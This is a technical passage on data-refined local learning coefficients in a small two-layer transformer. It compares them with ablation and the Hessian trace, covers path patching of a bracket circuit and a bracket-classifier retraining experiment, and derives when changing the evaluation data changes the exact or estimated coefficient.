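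The measures disagree about a few heads. The coefficient distinguishes 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly than the ablation scores do. The ablation scores make 0:0 look unlike the other multigram heads for much of training. This difference is informative because 0:0 at first spreads its attention over the spaces in the preceding text. The coefficient better indicates that 0:0 will become an ordinary multigram head. Wang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Sampling makes many small changes to a head's weights, while ablation makes one large change to its output.

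This comparison concerns the weight-refined coefficient. Wang and colleagues do not report ablation scores on code, so the data-refined result cannot be compared with its most direct competitor. One could ablate heads 1:6 and 1:7 in turn and measure how much the loss rises on code and on the Pile. If ablating 1:6 raised the loss on code much more than ablating 1:7 did, a few forward passes would have revealed the same specialisation as the sampling. Wang and colleagues used the coefficient to decide where to look and ablation to find examples, but nobody has shown that the coefficient was needed.

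### Comparison with the Hessian trace

The other rival measures the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures total curvature. For millions of weights the table is too large to compute, but the trace can be estimated from

Tr(H) = E[ vᵀHv ]

where v is a list of random entries, each +1 or −1. The products of different entries average out to zero, and the square of each entry is 1, so only the diagonal remains. Wang and colleagues used 50 such lists and 100 samples of text. To refine the measure to one head they differentiated only with respect to that head's weights, and to refine it to code they computed the loss on code.

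Curvature misses part of what the LLC measures, as the single-weight examples showed. But the sampling used to estimate the LLC needs careful tuning, while the trace's settings affect little besides the amount of noise in the result.

On the Pile, the trace of the whole network changes at two of the boundaries between stages, from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4. It does not distinguish LM2 from LM3, and it keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has mostly stopped rising. For single heads, the trace separates some of the types. In layer 1, head 1:7 peaks later than the others, but 1:6 could easily be mistaken for a multigram head. Several of the trace curves have long, noisy plateaus where the coefficient has an obvious peak, which makes it hard to tell when a head formed.

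The final order of the heads by trace is similar to their order by coefficient. Wang and colleagues consider such agreement significant because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the sampling uses first derivatives at many points, so their errors are unlikely to be the same. But the two methods are less independent than this suggests. When the pull towards w* is strong, a gently curved direction contributes to the estimated coefficient roughly in proportion to its curvature, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures.

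On code, the trace was much noisier and did not change at most stage boundaries. It did not appear to add any information to the traces on the Pile. Some earlier runs that used less compute had produced cleaner curves, so the procedure may be at fault, and Wang and colleagues call the results on code inconclusive. The plotted scale for single heads on code also extends well below zero. The trace cannot be negative at a minimum of the loss, so negative values would mean either that the estimates are very noisy or that the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the loss on code, although the definition of the data-refined LLC assumes that it is.

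## The whole network measured on other corpora and against simpler models

Changing the evaluation text affects different attention heads in different ways, but it mostly shifts the coefficient of the whole network up or down. Wang and colleagues estimated the data-refined LLC of the two-layer transformer, with all its weights free, on four groups of datasets at checkpoints throughout training. The curve differed clearly in shape from the ordinary LLC curve only on code.

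| Group | Datasets | Curve compared with the ordinary LLC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Common corpora | The Pile, Wikitext, TinyStories | Similar shape; on TinyStories the fall in LM3 flattens out |
| Scientific abstracts | Mathematics, computer science, physics, economics | Similar shape, with an especially pronounced fall in LM3 that continues into LM4 |
| Human languages | Web text in languages that use the Latin alphabet | Similar shape; the fall in LM3 flattens out |
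| Programming languages | Files from GitHub | Different shape; the fall in LM3 flattens out |

### Shape and height of the curves

The curves' similar shapes support the division of training into stages. Hoogland and colleagues placed the stage boundaries from one curve, estimated on the Pile. If the boundaries reflected some peculiarity of the Pile, they would probably fall elsewhere on the curves for Wikipedia articles or economics abstracts. But the curves are not independent evidence, because they all use the same checkpoints from the same training run, and an event that changes the weights broadly will appear in all of them.

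The heights of the curves are harder to interpret. A curve may be lower because the corpus uses fewer of the 5,000 tokens. Each token has its own 256 input weights, and if a corpus never contains that token, those weights can take any value without changing the loss on that corpus. The input weights for all the tokens total about 1.3 million, more than a third of the network. TinyStories contains short stories in simple words, so it probably leaves more of these weights unused than Wikitext does. Wang and colleagues do not separate this effect from differences in what the network computes on each corpus.

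The same problem affects their most specific result about height. Among the scientific abstracts, mathematics has the highest coefficient, followed by computer science, physics and economics:

λ(mathematics) > λ(computer science) > λ(physics) > λ(economics)

Wang and colleagues write that this order does not surprise them, but they give no reason and offer no test. Four fields can fall into 24 different orders, so predicting this one beforehand would have been some evidence that the coefficient tracks a property of the text. The paper reports the order only as a result. People may naturally think of mathematics as the most complex of the four subjects because of what the abstracts mean to them, but a network with three million weights can capture very little of that meaning. The fields also differ in how many symbols they use, how often they repeat terms and how well the network predicts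 them. Comparing abstracts matched on these properties would show whether the order depends on the subject.

### The shifted stage boundaries

The boundaries shift somewhat on other datasets. On the original curve, the coefficient falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Much of this fall disappears on TinyStories and on the human and programming languages. On the remaining datasets, it comes slightly earlier, between about steps 5,500 and 8,000.

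Wang and colleagues think the earlier fall is probably caused by their estimator, not the data. The original curve used nβ = 23 and the new ones used nβ = 30, which probes the loss at a finer tolerance. This explanation is plausible. Read literally, their description includes the Pile among the datasets where the fall comes earlier. If so, the timing changed even though the text did not.

The change of setting explains the flattening less well. All the new curves use the setting of 30, yet the fall flattens out on TinyStories and is especially pronounced on scientific abstracts. A change common to all the datasets cannot produce opposite effects unless it interacts with the data. Estimating a few of the curves at both 23 and 30 would settle the question, and at the published settings would take only 800 sampling steps per checkpoint and dataset.

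The different shape of the curve on code fits the measurements on single heads. The stage of training when the induction mechanism develops stands out on code, and the induction heads are the heads whose coefficients are higher on code than on the Pile.

### Simpler transformers as a reference

Wang and colleagues also made particular stages more visible by keeping the inputs from the Pile and relabelling them with a smaller transformer's predictions, using the KL loss given earlier. The preprint puts a minus sign in front of this loss, which must be a mistake, since the sampler would then favour weights whose predictions differ as much as possible from the smaller transformer's.

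They trained two such reference models in the same way as the main network. The zero-layer model has no attention heads, so information cannot move between positions, and it can learn little more than which token tends to follow the current one. The one-layer model has attention heads, so it can learn short sequences with gaps, such as a word that becomes likely when a certain other word appeared earlier. But no head can use the output of another, so the model cannot form the induction mechanism, which needs two layers.

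Using the zero-layer model as the reference reveals LM1, the stage in which the network learns pairs of tokens, and using the one-layer model reveals LM2, in which it learns longer sequences. This is because the two-layer transformer behaves like each of the smaller models in turn. At the end of LM1 it predicts almost entirely from the current token, as the zero-layer model does. It then starts to use context and comes to resemble the one-layer model, until the two diverge around LM3. The training loss doesn't show this succession because it falls whenever predictions improve, whatever the network has learned.

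The estimates are harder to interpret after the network has diverged from a reference model. A falling coefficient may mean that fewer weights matter for the simple predictions, or it may fall because the checkpoint is no longer a minimum of the relabelled loss.

### From the one-layer reference to a circuit

Whole-network curves show when a change happens but not where in the network, so Wang and colleagues applied the one-layer reference to single heads. They wanted to know how the network predicts sequences that are too complex for one layer. Because the two-layer network stops behaving like a one-layer model around LM3, they expected the layers to begin cooperating then. They also suspected that this cooperation would displace some of the simpler sequences the heads had already learned.

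Wang and colleagues tracked each head's weight-refined LLC on the Pile and its coefficient for the one-layer model's predictions. The two sets of curves are similar early in training and diverge around LM3, when the coefficients for the one-layer predictions decline relative to those for the Pile. The researchers interpret this as a relative loss of information, in all the heads, about the simple sequences that one layer can predict.

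During LM3, the relabelled coefficients of the multigram heads in layer 0 begin to fall while those in layer 1 still rise. The layer 1 coefficients begin to fall only in LM5, and those of its multigram heads fall much less than in layer 0.

The previous-token, current-token and induction heads show large relative declines because they still help to predict simple sequences at step 8,500 and later take on other roles. This does not explain the decline in the multigram heads of layer 0, which ablation shows mainly help to predict memorised sequences throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that these heads stop handling some of their simple sequences and begin to supply information to the multigram heads of layer 1.

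They first applied the mean-ablation test they had used to label the heads, at step 8,500 and at the end of training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helps to complete words such as "Fitzgerald", "transactions" and "transformation". By the end, none of these are among the predictions most affected by ablating it. Those are largely closing brackets and similar patterns, which head 1:5 in the next layer specialises in. Head 0:7 also helps at first to complete comparisons of the form "more … than", which head 1:1 later takes over.

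In another example, head 0:0 predicts the word "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500, and head 1:0 seems not to contribute. By step 50,000, head 1:0 makes this prediction instead. Head 0:0 still helps predict the same letters, but only where they complete a word such as "Santiago" or "archipelago".

These examples show that the layer 0 heads change roles, but they are weaker evidence that the heads have lost earlier abilities. The list of the thousand most affected predictions is a ranking, so if a head becomes very important for brackets, they can push "Fitzgerald" off its list even though the head predicts that name as well as before. Tracking the effect of ablation on a fixed set of words would distinguish this displacement from a real loss. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that the layer 0 heads begin "forgetting", but in the appendix they prefer to avoid the word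 because its meaning is unclear.

**Path patching on brackets.** The most direct test asks whether head 1:5 relies on the layer 0 multigram heads. Simply ablating those five heads would not answer this, because they also affect the network's predictions in other ways. Path patching isolates the one connection:

1. Run the network with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of head 1:5.
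2. Run the network again without any ablation, but insert the saved output in place of 1:5's own.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact network. Any difference must come from the effect of the layer 0 heads on 1:5.

Wang and colleagues did this path patching at checkpoints throughout training, on artificial sentences with nested or unnested parentheses. For comparison, they also ablated head 1:5 itself, which raises the loss sharply. On nested parentheses, path patching also raises the loss, starting at the point in training they had expected from the coefficients. On unnested parentheses, it raises the loss during stage LM4, but the effect is small by the end of LM5.

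This is causal evidence, since the experiment changes one route through the network and leaves the others intact. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence also matters, because if replacing the layer 0 outputs merely gave 1:5 unfamiliar input, the damage at the end of training should be about as large for unnested parentheses. Matching a single pair requires only finding the opening parenthesis, but nesting requires tracking which ones are still open, which plausibly takes two layers. Wang and colleagues know of no earlier discovery of a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. They did not work out the circuit's algorithm or compare it with the known constructions for transformers that recognise nested brackets.

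**Composition scores.** The remaining evidence comes from the weights alone. For a head h₁ in layer 0 and a head h₂ in layer 1, the K-composition score is

‖ W_QK W_OV ‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )

W_OV belongs to h₁ and determines what it writes into the vector at each position. W_QK belongs to h₂ and determines how it matches the current position with earlier ones to set its attention. The double bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A high score means that h₁ writes in directions that h₂ reads when computing its attention.

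The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fall during LM2 and begin to rise again in LM4. Any one layer 0 head's scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads rise and fall together. The scores between multigram heads and induction heads begin to fall over the same period. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of coordination the multigram circuit.

The scores show that a connection became stronger, but not what information passes through it. Their timing also fits the proposal only roughly, because the relabelled coefficients of the layer 0 heads fall in LM3, before the scores start to rise. The heads would therefore have begun to lose simple sequences before the new connections strengthened.

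The coefficient suggested which heads to examine and when they might change. It could not show that one head depends on another, because it measures how the loss responds to changes in a single head while the rest stay fixed. Path patching showed such a dependence, but only for one receiving head and one kind of pattern. The claim that the other layer 1 multigram heads rely on layer 0 in the same way, for phrases as well as brackets, is an inference from the composition scores and examples such as "ago".

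The researchers could have found the same heads from the composition scores, which need no sampling. But eight heads in each layer form 64 pairs, and three kinds of composition for each pair make 192 curves to inspect. The coefficients gave them a reason to look at the multigram heads, where they had not expected a large decline.

### Retraining on the changed data

*Patterning* tests whether a coefficient measured on new data predicts what a network would learn from those data, which none of these experiments does. It uses the small transformers that classify strings of brackets. These networks learn either to check the nesting or to compare the counts. Both rules give the right answer on every training example, because the training set leaves out strings with equal counts but wrong nesting. A network's score on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since a nesting model rejects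 them and scores close to 1, while a counting model accepts them and scores close to 0.

The prediction comes from the free energy formula. Suppose that two solutions A and B compete. Their relative probability under the Bayesian posterior is, apart from smaller terms,

log [ p(A)/p(B) ] = n (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If both solutions have the same loss, only the coefficients matter, and a difference of 1 makes the one with the lower coefficient n times as probable. Changing the data so that one rule's coefficient rises relative to the other's should therefore make training less likely to find that rule. This assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, which has some support but no general proof.

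In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet chose the changes by measuring how strongly individual strings affect the coefficient of each rule in 30 trained models. They then generated more strings of two kinds. Almost nested strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Almost equal strings have nearly the same number of opening and closing brackets, but at most points more brackets have closed than opened. They measured the 15 models mentioned earlier and also trained 100 new ones on each dataset, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the examples.

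| Data | Coefficient of nesting models | Coefficient of counting models | Mean score of retrained models on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Much higher | Nearly unchanged | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | Much lower | Slightly lower | 0.497 |

Both results agree with the measured coefficients. When the coefficient of the nesting models rose, all 100 new models learned to count. When it fell more than the counting models' coefficient, more of the new models learned to check nesting. The second result is more interesting because the coefficients correctly predicted the direction of the shift, even though the strings had not changed them as Wang and Murfet intended.

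Only two changes of data test the theory, and the coefficients predict the direction of each shift but not its size. The almost equal strings also have a weaker effect, which Wang and Murfet attribute to how common each kind of string already was in the original data. A simpler account predicts the same two directions. Almost nested strings differ from correct ones mainly in their counts, so they reward a network for counting exactly. Almost equal strings have badly wrong nesting, so a network that checks nesting can reject them easily. A stronger test would use a change of data for which this account and the coefficients predict different outcomes.

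## What restricting or reweighting the inputs does to the exact coefficient

The results so far are all estimates. For simple models, we can calculate the exact coefficient by hand, which shows when changing the data can raise or lower it.

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) cites an exact result for mixtures of Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts. If the model has H components and r of them generated the data, the coefficient is (3r + H − 2)/4. A model with two components has three free parameters, so the regular value is 3/2. The coefficient equals that value if both components generated the data, and falls to 3/4 if only one did.

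In that example the best parameters change with the data. A data-refined LLC keeps the checkpoint fixed. If only the inputs change, a few simple rules cover most cases.

### Rules for comparing losses

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss on the training distribution q, and K′(w) the excess loss on the evaluation distribution q′. Watanabe (2022) lists several properties of the coefficient in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, and three are enough here.

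- **Comparison.** If K₁ ≤ c·K₂ near w* for some constant c, then λ₁ ≤ λ₂.
- **Sums.** If a loss is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, the coefficients of the terms add.
- **Products.** If a loss is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs.

The comparison rule follows from the definition by volume. Wherever K₂ is below ε, K₁ is below cε, so the volume for K₁ at tolerance cε is at least the volume for K₂ at tolerance ε. The constant c changes the size of the volume but not how fast it shrinks as ε decreases. By the product rule, (w₁w₂)² has a coefficient of 1/2 at zero, because w₁² and w₂² each have a coefficient of 1/2.

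The results below on reweighting, restriction and conflict are derived here from the comparison rule and are not published theorems about the data-refined LLC. They also hold for a single component if all other weights are frozen, so that K and K′ are functions of that component's weights alone.

### Reweighting

Suppose that at w* the model gives the true output distribution for every input. For a language model, this means that its probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token after every context. The excess loss at an input x is then a KL divergence k(x, w), which is never negative, and

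K(w) = Σ q(x) k(x, w)  and  K′(w) = Σ q′(x) k(x, w)

If the ratio q′(x)/q(x) always lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, then

c₁ K(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ c₂ K(w)

The comparison rule applies in both directions, so reweighting the inputs does not change the exact LLC under these conditions. In the two-weight model with training loss 0.9w₁² + 0.1w₂², replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with any other positive proportions also gives a coefficient of 1.

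The condition on the ratio is easy to satisfy for language models. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and at most 1,024 positions allow only finitely many contexts, so the ratio has positive upper and lower bounds whenever the same contexts can occur under both distributions. A context that makes up half the data then counts as much towards the exact coefficient as one that makes up a billionth of it. In estimates at a finite tolerance, the two may count unequally.

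The condition on w* is much stronger, and no real language model meets it. But one can make it true by changing the targets. When Ji and colleagues relabel the inputs with the checkpoint's own predictions, w* is correct everywhere by construction. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a similar "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the checkpoint:

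L_B(w) = average over inputs x of ‖ f_w(x) − f_w*(x) ‖²

One of their reasons is that two different functions can have the same average loss, and a measure of a network's internal freedom should distinguish between them. With either kind of relabelling, reweighting does not change the exact coefficient, however poor the checkpoint's predictions are.

But relabelling can itself change the coefficient. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the coefficient for the behavioral loss is at least as high as for the training loss, but this can fail when the model cannot fit the data. Suppose a model outputs w² when the correct output is −1. The squared error is (w² + 1)², so the excess loss relative to w = 0 is 2w² + w⁴, and the coefficient there is 1/2. The behavioral loss at the same point is w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4.

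### Restriction

Dropping inputs sets some of the ratios q′(x)/q(x) to zero, so only one of the two inequalities survives. Let the chosen subset make up a share p of the training data, with loss L′, and let L″ be the loss on the remaining data. Then L = pL′ + (1 − p)L″. If w* is a local minimum on both parts, neither excess loss can be negative near w*, so

K(w) = p K′(w) + (1 − p) K″(w) ≥ p K′(w)

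This means that K′ ≤ K/p, and the comparison rule gives

λ(w*; q′) ≤ λ(w*)

**The exact LLC on the subset cannot exceed the exact LLC on all the data.** This holds whether the subset is one per cent of the data or ninety, because the share p affects only the constant. It also means that if w* is a local minimum on every source in the Pile, the coefficient on the Pile is at least as high as the highest coefficient on any source, rather than an average over the sources. In the two-weight model, the coefficient is 1/2 on each kind of input and 1 on all the data.

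Here w* can be wrong about individual inputs, provided that no small change of weights would improve either part as a whole. Training does not guarantee even this. At a minimum of the training loss the two gradients only have to cancel:

p ∇L′(w*) + (1 − p) ∇L″(w*) = 0

A network with plenty of spare capacity might reach a minimum of the loss both on code and on the rest of the data. In a network with three million weights that learns from billions of tokens, some small change to the weights would probably improve predictions on code and worsen them on everything else. If so, the checkpoint is not a minimum on code, and the definition of the data-refined LLC does not apply to it.

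The volume formula of Wang and colleagues still gives a number in this situation, because it uses the absolute difference in loss, but it is uninformative. Where the gradient is not zero, the weights whose loss on the subset differs from L′(w*) by less than ε form a thin slab around a surface of equal loss. Halving ε halves the slab's thickness, so the exponent is 1 for every network.

### Conflict between the parts

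The coefficient can rise on a subset if w* is a minimum there but not on the remaining data. Take a model with a single weight w and two equally common kinds of input. On the first kind, the model outputs w/√2 and the right answer is 0. On the second kind, it outputs w² and the right answer is 1/4. The squared errors are

first kind: w²/2

second kind: (w² − 1/4)² = −w²/2 + w⁴ + 1/16

The quadratic terms cancel in the average, so the loss on all the data exceeds its value at w = 0 by w⁴/2. The exact LLC is therefore 1/4 on all the data, and restricting to the first kind of input doubles it to 1/2. The checkpoint w = 0 minimizes the loss on the full data and on the first kind of input. On the second kind, it is a local maximum of the loss, and the model is exactly right at w = 1/2 and w = −1/2.

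This rise depends on a precise balance. If the first kind of input makes up 51 per cent of the data, the excess loss on the mixture becomes 0.01w² + 0.49w⁴, and the coefficient jumps to 1/2. With 49 per cent, w = 0 is no longer a minimum. (Reweighting changes the coefficient here because the model is wrong on the second kind of input.)

The exact coefficient can rise on a subset where w* remains a minimum only if there is a similar balance. By the comparison rule, a rise requires that no constant multiple of K bounds K′ near w*. Some sequence of weights must then approach w* with K/K′ tending to zero, so that improvement on the remaining data cancels almost all of the damage on the subset. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in a trained network unless a symmetry enforces it, but approximate cancellation may be common.

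Dividing a corpus by source almost always creates some conflict between the parts. A short context such as "The" has different continuations in different sources but doesn't show which source it came from, so the network's best prediction is a compromise that is wrong for both parts. Choosing contexts by their content avoids this particular problem, because all occurrences of a context are then in the same part.

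New inputs can also raise the coefficient without any conflict. Suppose the two-weight model was trained only on the common inputs, but w₂ happened to have the right value. The coefficient on the training data would be 1/2. Adding the rare inputs to the evaluation data would raise it to 1, because the model's output on those inputs depends on w₂.

### A model with both kinds of slack

When the coefficient is low, part of the reason may lie in how the model uses its weights and part in the inputs. A model with three weights shows the difference:

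y = ab·x₁ + c·x₂

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 0 on half the inputs and to √2 or −√2 equally often on the rest, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the right answer is x₂, and take the checkpoint a = b = 0 and c = 1. The average squared error is

(ab)² + (c − 1)²

because the cross term averages to zero. The two terms involve separate weights and each has a coefficient of 1/2, so the LLC is 1. A regular model with three weights would have 3/2.

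On the inputs with x₁ = 0, only (c − 1)² remains, so the LLC falls from 1 to 1/2 even though no weight has changed.

The gap between 3/2 and 1 comes from the parametrisation. The output depends on a and b only through their product, so we cannot determine the two weights separately from any choice of inputs. Replacing ab with a single weight g would remove this gap, since a regular model with two weights has a coefficient of 1. The gap between 1 and 1/2 comes from the data. If even one per cent of the evaluation inputs had a nonzero x₁, the LLC would be 1 again.

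At this checkpoint the model does not use the term ab·x₁. For an example where it does, let the correct output be x₁ + x₂ and the checkpoint be a = b = c = 1.

| Evaluation inputs | Excess loss, up to a constant factor | LLC | Weights that can vary freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² | 1 | a and b, if their product stays the same |
| Those with x₁ = 0 | (c − 1)² | 1/2 | a and b, without restriction |
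| Those with x₁ = x₂ | (ab + c − 2)² | 1/2 | All three, if ab + c stays the same |

A low value can thus have three causes:

- **The component is unused on these inputs.** When x₁ = 0, the term ab·x₁ contributes nothing to the output.
- **The computation leaves slack.** On the full data the model needs the product ab, but one can double a and halve b without changing any prediction.
- **The inputs vary too little.** When x₁ = x₂, the model uses every weight, but an increase in c can make up for a decrease in ab. Inputs on which x₁ and x₂ differ would reveal the change.

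The last two rows of the table have the same coefficient, so the coefficient alone is not enough to identify the cause. Ablation distinguishes the two cases. Setting ab to zero changes no output when x₁ = 0, but halves every nonzero output when x₁ = x₂.

How much slack is attributed to the data rather than the computation also depends on the choice of reference data. The training distribution may not test every weight. For example, it doesn't test the input weights of a token that never occurs in training. Slack that remains on the training data is due to the computation only if no other inputs would remove it.

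### Linearly dependent activations

When x₁ = x₂, the free direction involves both terms of the model. The estimator for a single head's coefficient freezes the other components, so they cannot compensate for changes in the head, and the coefficient would not include such a direction. Inputs with too little variety therefore lower a single component's coefficient only if that component's own weights can compensate for one another.

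Bushnaq and colleagues describe how this happens inside a layer. A layer multiplies its incoming vector of activations f(x), the numbers that the previous layer produced, by a weight matrix W. Suppose the activations satisfy the same linear equation on every input in the dataset:

c₁f₁(x) + c₂f₂(x) + … = 0

Suppose the entries of f(x) satisfy a linear equation c₁f₁(x) + c₂f₂(x) + … = 0 on every input in the restricted set. The condition x₁ = x₂ is an equation of this kind, since it can be written x₁ − x₂ = 0. Adding any multiple of (c₁, c₂, …) to any row of W then leaves W f(x) unchanged on these inputs. W has one row for each output of the layer, so each such equation frees one direction in weight space per output. If the weights along these directions would otherwise contribute quadratic terms, the LLC falls by half the number of outputs.

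The effect can be large. In the two-layer transformer, the matrices that compute a head's queries, keys and values each turn a vector of 256 numbers into one of 32. If the vectors that reach the head on some set of texts covered only 100 of the 256 dimensions, each matrix would have 156 × 32 = 4,992 free directions. The three matrices together would have 14,976, nearly half the number of weights in the head (roughly 33,000), even if the head were essential for predicting those texts.

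This particularly affects artificial datasets. If a model's first layer receives token vectors without positional information, texts that use only ten different tokens give it at most ten different vectors. The coefficients of the heads in that layer may then be low regardless of what the heads compute, which is a reason to be cautious about measurements on strings of brackets.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify two further sources of freedom that depend on the dataset. One is that later layers may not respond to part of a layer's output on these inputs, with an unused component as the extreme case. The weights that produce this part are then free to second order, although higher-order terms may still constrain them.

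The other source is synchronisation, which occurs when two attention heads in the same layer attend to the same positions on every input. Part of what one head transmits can then move to the other head, which gives 2d² additional free directions for heads with d-dimensional values, or 2,048 in the two-layer transformer. Heads are more likely to be synchronised on a narrow dataset. For example, at the first token of a text, every head can attend only to that token, so all the heads in a layer are synchronised if the evaluation distribution contains only predictions made there.

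Some changes to the parameters leave the network's output the same on any data. A head's effect on the rest of the network depends on the product of its value and output matrices, much as the model above depends on ab. This leaves d² free directions, or 1,024 per head in the two-layer transformer, and the query and key matrices have as many again. Together, these symmetries lower the regular value for one head, about 16,500, by roughly 1,000. They therefore explain very little of the gap between the regular value and the estimates of 20 to 50.

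Weights that are free on one dataset may matter on another. Bushnaq and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero unless they help to reduce the loss. If a direction of the activations never occurs in training, weight decay tends to remove the weights that act on it, so they do little harm when the direction appears later. This argument does not apply to the data-refined LLC, because the directions missing from the chosen inputs may have been in use throughout training. In that case, the weights that act on them are still present and needed for other inputs. A low coefficient on a subset therefore does not mean that the free weights are safe to delete.

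Wang and colleagues choose a subset of the data, then measure the degeneracy on it. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), studies the same kind of degeneracy by searching for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs, and it finds those inputs in the process. It identifies which directions are free, whereas the coefficient only measures how much freedom there is.

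### Learning on one distribution and predicting on another

Singular learning theory dealt with changes of input distribution long before the data-refined LLC. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Without such a shift, according to Watanabe, a Bayesian learner's expected loss after n examples exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n.

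Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, studied how this error behaves when the new examples come from a different distribution from the training data. They proved an upper bound that holds under very general conditions, including for singular models. They also found that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the two distributions match, become important when the distributions differ.

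This is probably because the standard derivation subtracts the free energy for n examples from the free energy for n + 1 to get the expected error, and terms that do not grow with n cancel. If the additional example comes from another distribution, the two free energies refer to different kinds of data, and terms that depend on the data no longer have to cancel. Yamazaki and colleagues also proposed a modified free energy for choosing models under a particular shift. A follow-up paper, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2008), reported experiments that agreed with the theory. In some cases the results also depended heavily on the basis function used to build the regression model.

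This theory does not describe the data-refined LLC, even though both involve two distributions. In the work of Yamazaki and colleagues, the training distribution determines the posterior and the second distribution only tests the predictions. In the data-refined LLC, q′ determines the posterior as well as the scoring, and q matters only because it produced the checkpoint. Of the quantities discussed earlier, the closest to their setting is the cross-scored rise, which uses q for sampling and q′ for scoring.

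The comparison of losses also bounds that quantity. If w* is correct at every input and q′(x)/q(x) never exceeds M, then K′ ≤ M·K, so the cross-scored rise is at most M times the rise on q, or about Mλ. For the rare inputs in the two-weight model, M = 10 and λ = 1, so the bound is 10, while the actual value was 5. The possible error grows as the chosen inputs become rarer in training, but under the same conditions the data-refined LLC never exceeds λ. A low data-refined LLC therefore does not guarantee that a learner trained on q will predict well on q′.

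The later *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) makes this kind of error easier to estimate when the data are weighted differently in fitting a model and in evaluating it. Its estimate requires only one sampling run, and under mild conditions the bias vanishes as the amount of data grows, for both singular and regular models.

### The induction heads on code

These results narrow down why the induction heads' coefficients are higher on code than on the Pile. If the code were a subset of the training data, and the checkpoint were a local minimum with respect to the head's weights on both the code and the remaining data, the exact coefficient could not be higher on the code. So either at least one of these assumptions is false, or the estimate does not track the exact coefficient.

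The first assumption is false because CodeParrot is not part of the Pile. It may contain kinds of input missing from the training data, and these can raise the exact coefficient without any conflict. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the Pile also takes its code from GitHub and the induction heads already work on ordinary prose. Measuring the heads on the Pile's own code would settle whether it is.

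Code and prose may also conflict, in that a head that serves both probably has weights that are ideal for neither. But a rise in the exact coefficient would require the delicate cancellation described above, and if the checkpoint is not a minimum on code, the coefficient is not defined there.

The remaining possibility is that the estimates depend on something that does not affect the exact coefficient. Wang and colleagues' explanation, the frequency of induction patterns in code, fits this possibility. Frequency does not affect the exact coefficient when the model is correct at every input, but it affects how much the loss rises when the weights change by a given amount, which is what the sampler records. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* shows that practical estimates are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data, which is a related reason to distinguish the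 estimates from the exact coefficient.

The same doubt applies to the fall in the multigram heads' coefficients, even though restriction can lower the exact coefficient. Code files contain comments, licences and documentation in English, so phrases such as "years ago" occasionally occur in them. If the weights that store a phrase affect the loss on even a few of these files, they can count towards the exact coefficient as much as they do on the Pile. The estimated fall may therefore occur because the phrases are rare in code, not because they are absent.

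Researchers could test this explanation by relabelling the Pile with the checkpoint's predictions and then restricting it to the code it contains. The checkpoint would then be a minimum on every subset, so a head's exact coefficient could not be higher on code than on the whole Pile. If the estimates for the induction heads still rose, the rise would have to come from the estimation rather than from conflict or new inputs.

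## Why estimates change when the exact coefficient does not

Unlike the exact coefficient, the estimator uses a fixed tolerance and a fixed pull towards the checkpoint, so changing the data can change the estimate even when the exact coefficient stays the same. When the loss is quadratic near w*, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### How much each direction counts

Suppose that near w* the excess loss is

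K(w) = ½ Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where aᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the second derivative of the loss. Every direction with positive curvature adds 1/2 to the exact LLC, however small the curvature is.

Under the local posterior, the displacement in direction i is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβaᵢ + γ), since both the loss and the pull towards w* confine it. The average excess loss from this direction is ½aᵢ times the variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

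λ̂ = Σ ½ · nβaᵢ / (nβaᵢ + γ)

A direction therefore contributes nearly 1/2 only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, γ/nβ is about 6.7, and a direction with exactly that curvature contributes 1/4. A direction must have a curvature of about 127 for its contribution to be within five per cent of 1/2.

| Curvature | Estimate at nβ = 30, γ = 200 | Estimate at nβ = 10, γ = 300 | Exact value |
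|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1/2 |

The settings nβ = 10 and γ = 300 come from experiments that *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* mentions on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. These settings put the threshold at 30, so the resulting values are not directly comparable with those for the two-layer transformer. The table also assumes that the draws follow the local posterior exactly, but SGLD's finite steps add an error that is largest in steep directions.

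Well below the threshold, a direction contributes about nβaᵢ/(2γ), which is proportional to its curvature. Higher-order terms contribute even less. The loss w⁴ has an exact coefficient of 1/4, but at nβ = 30 and γ = 200 its estimate is only about 0.002, because the draws stay so close to zero that w⁴ is tiny.

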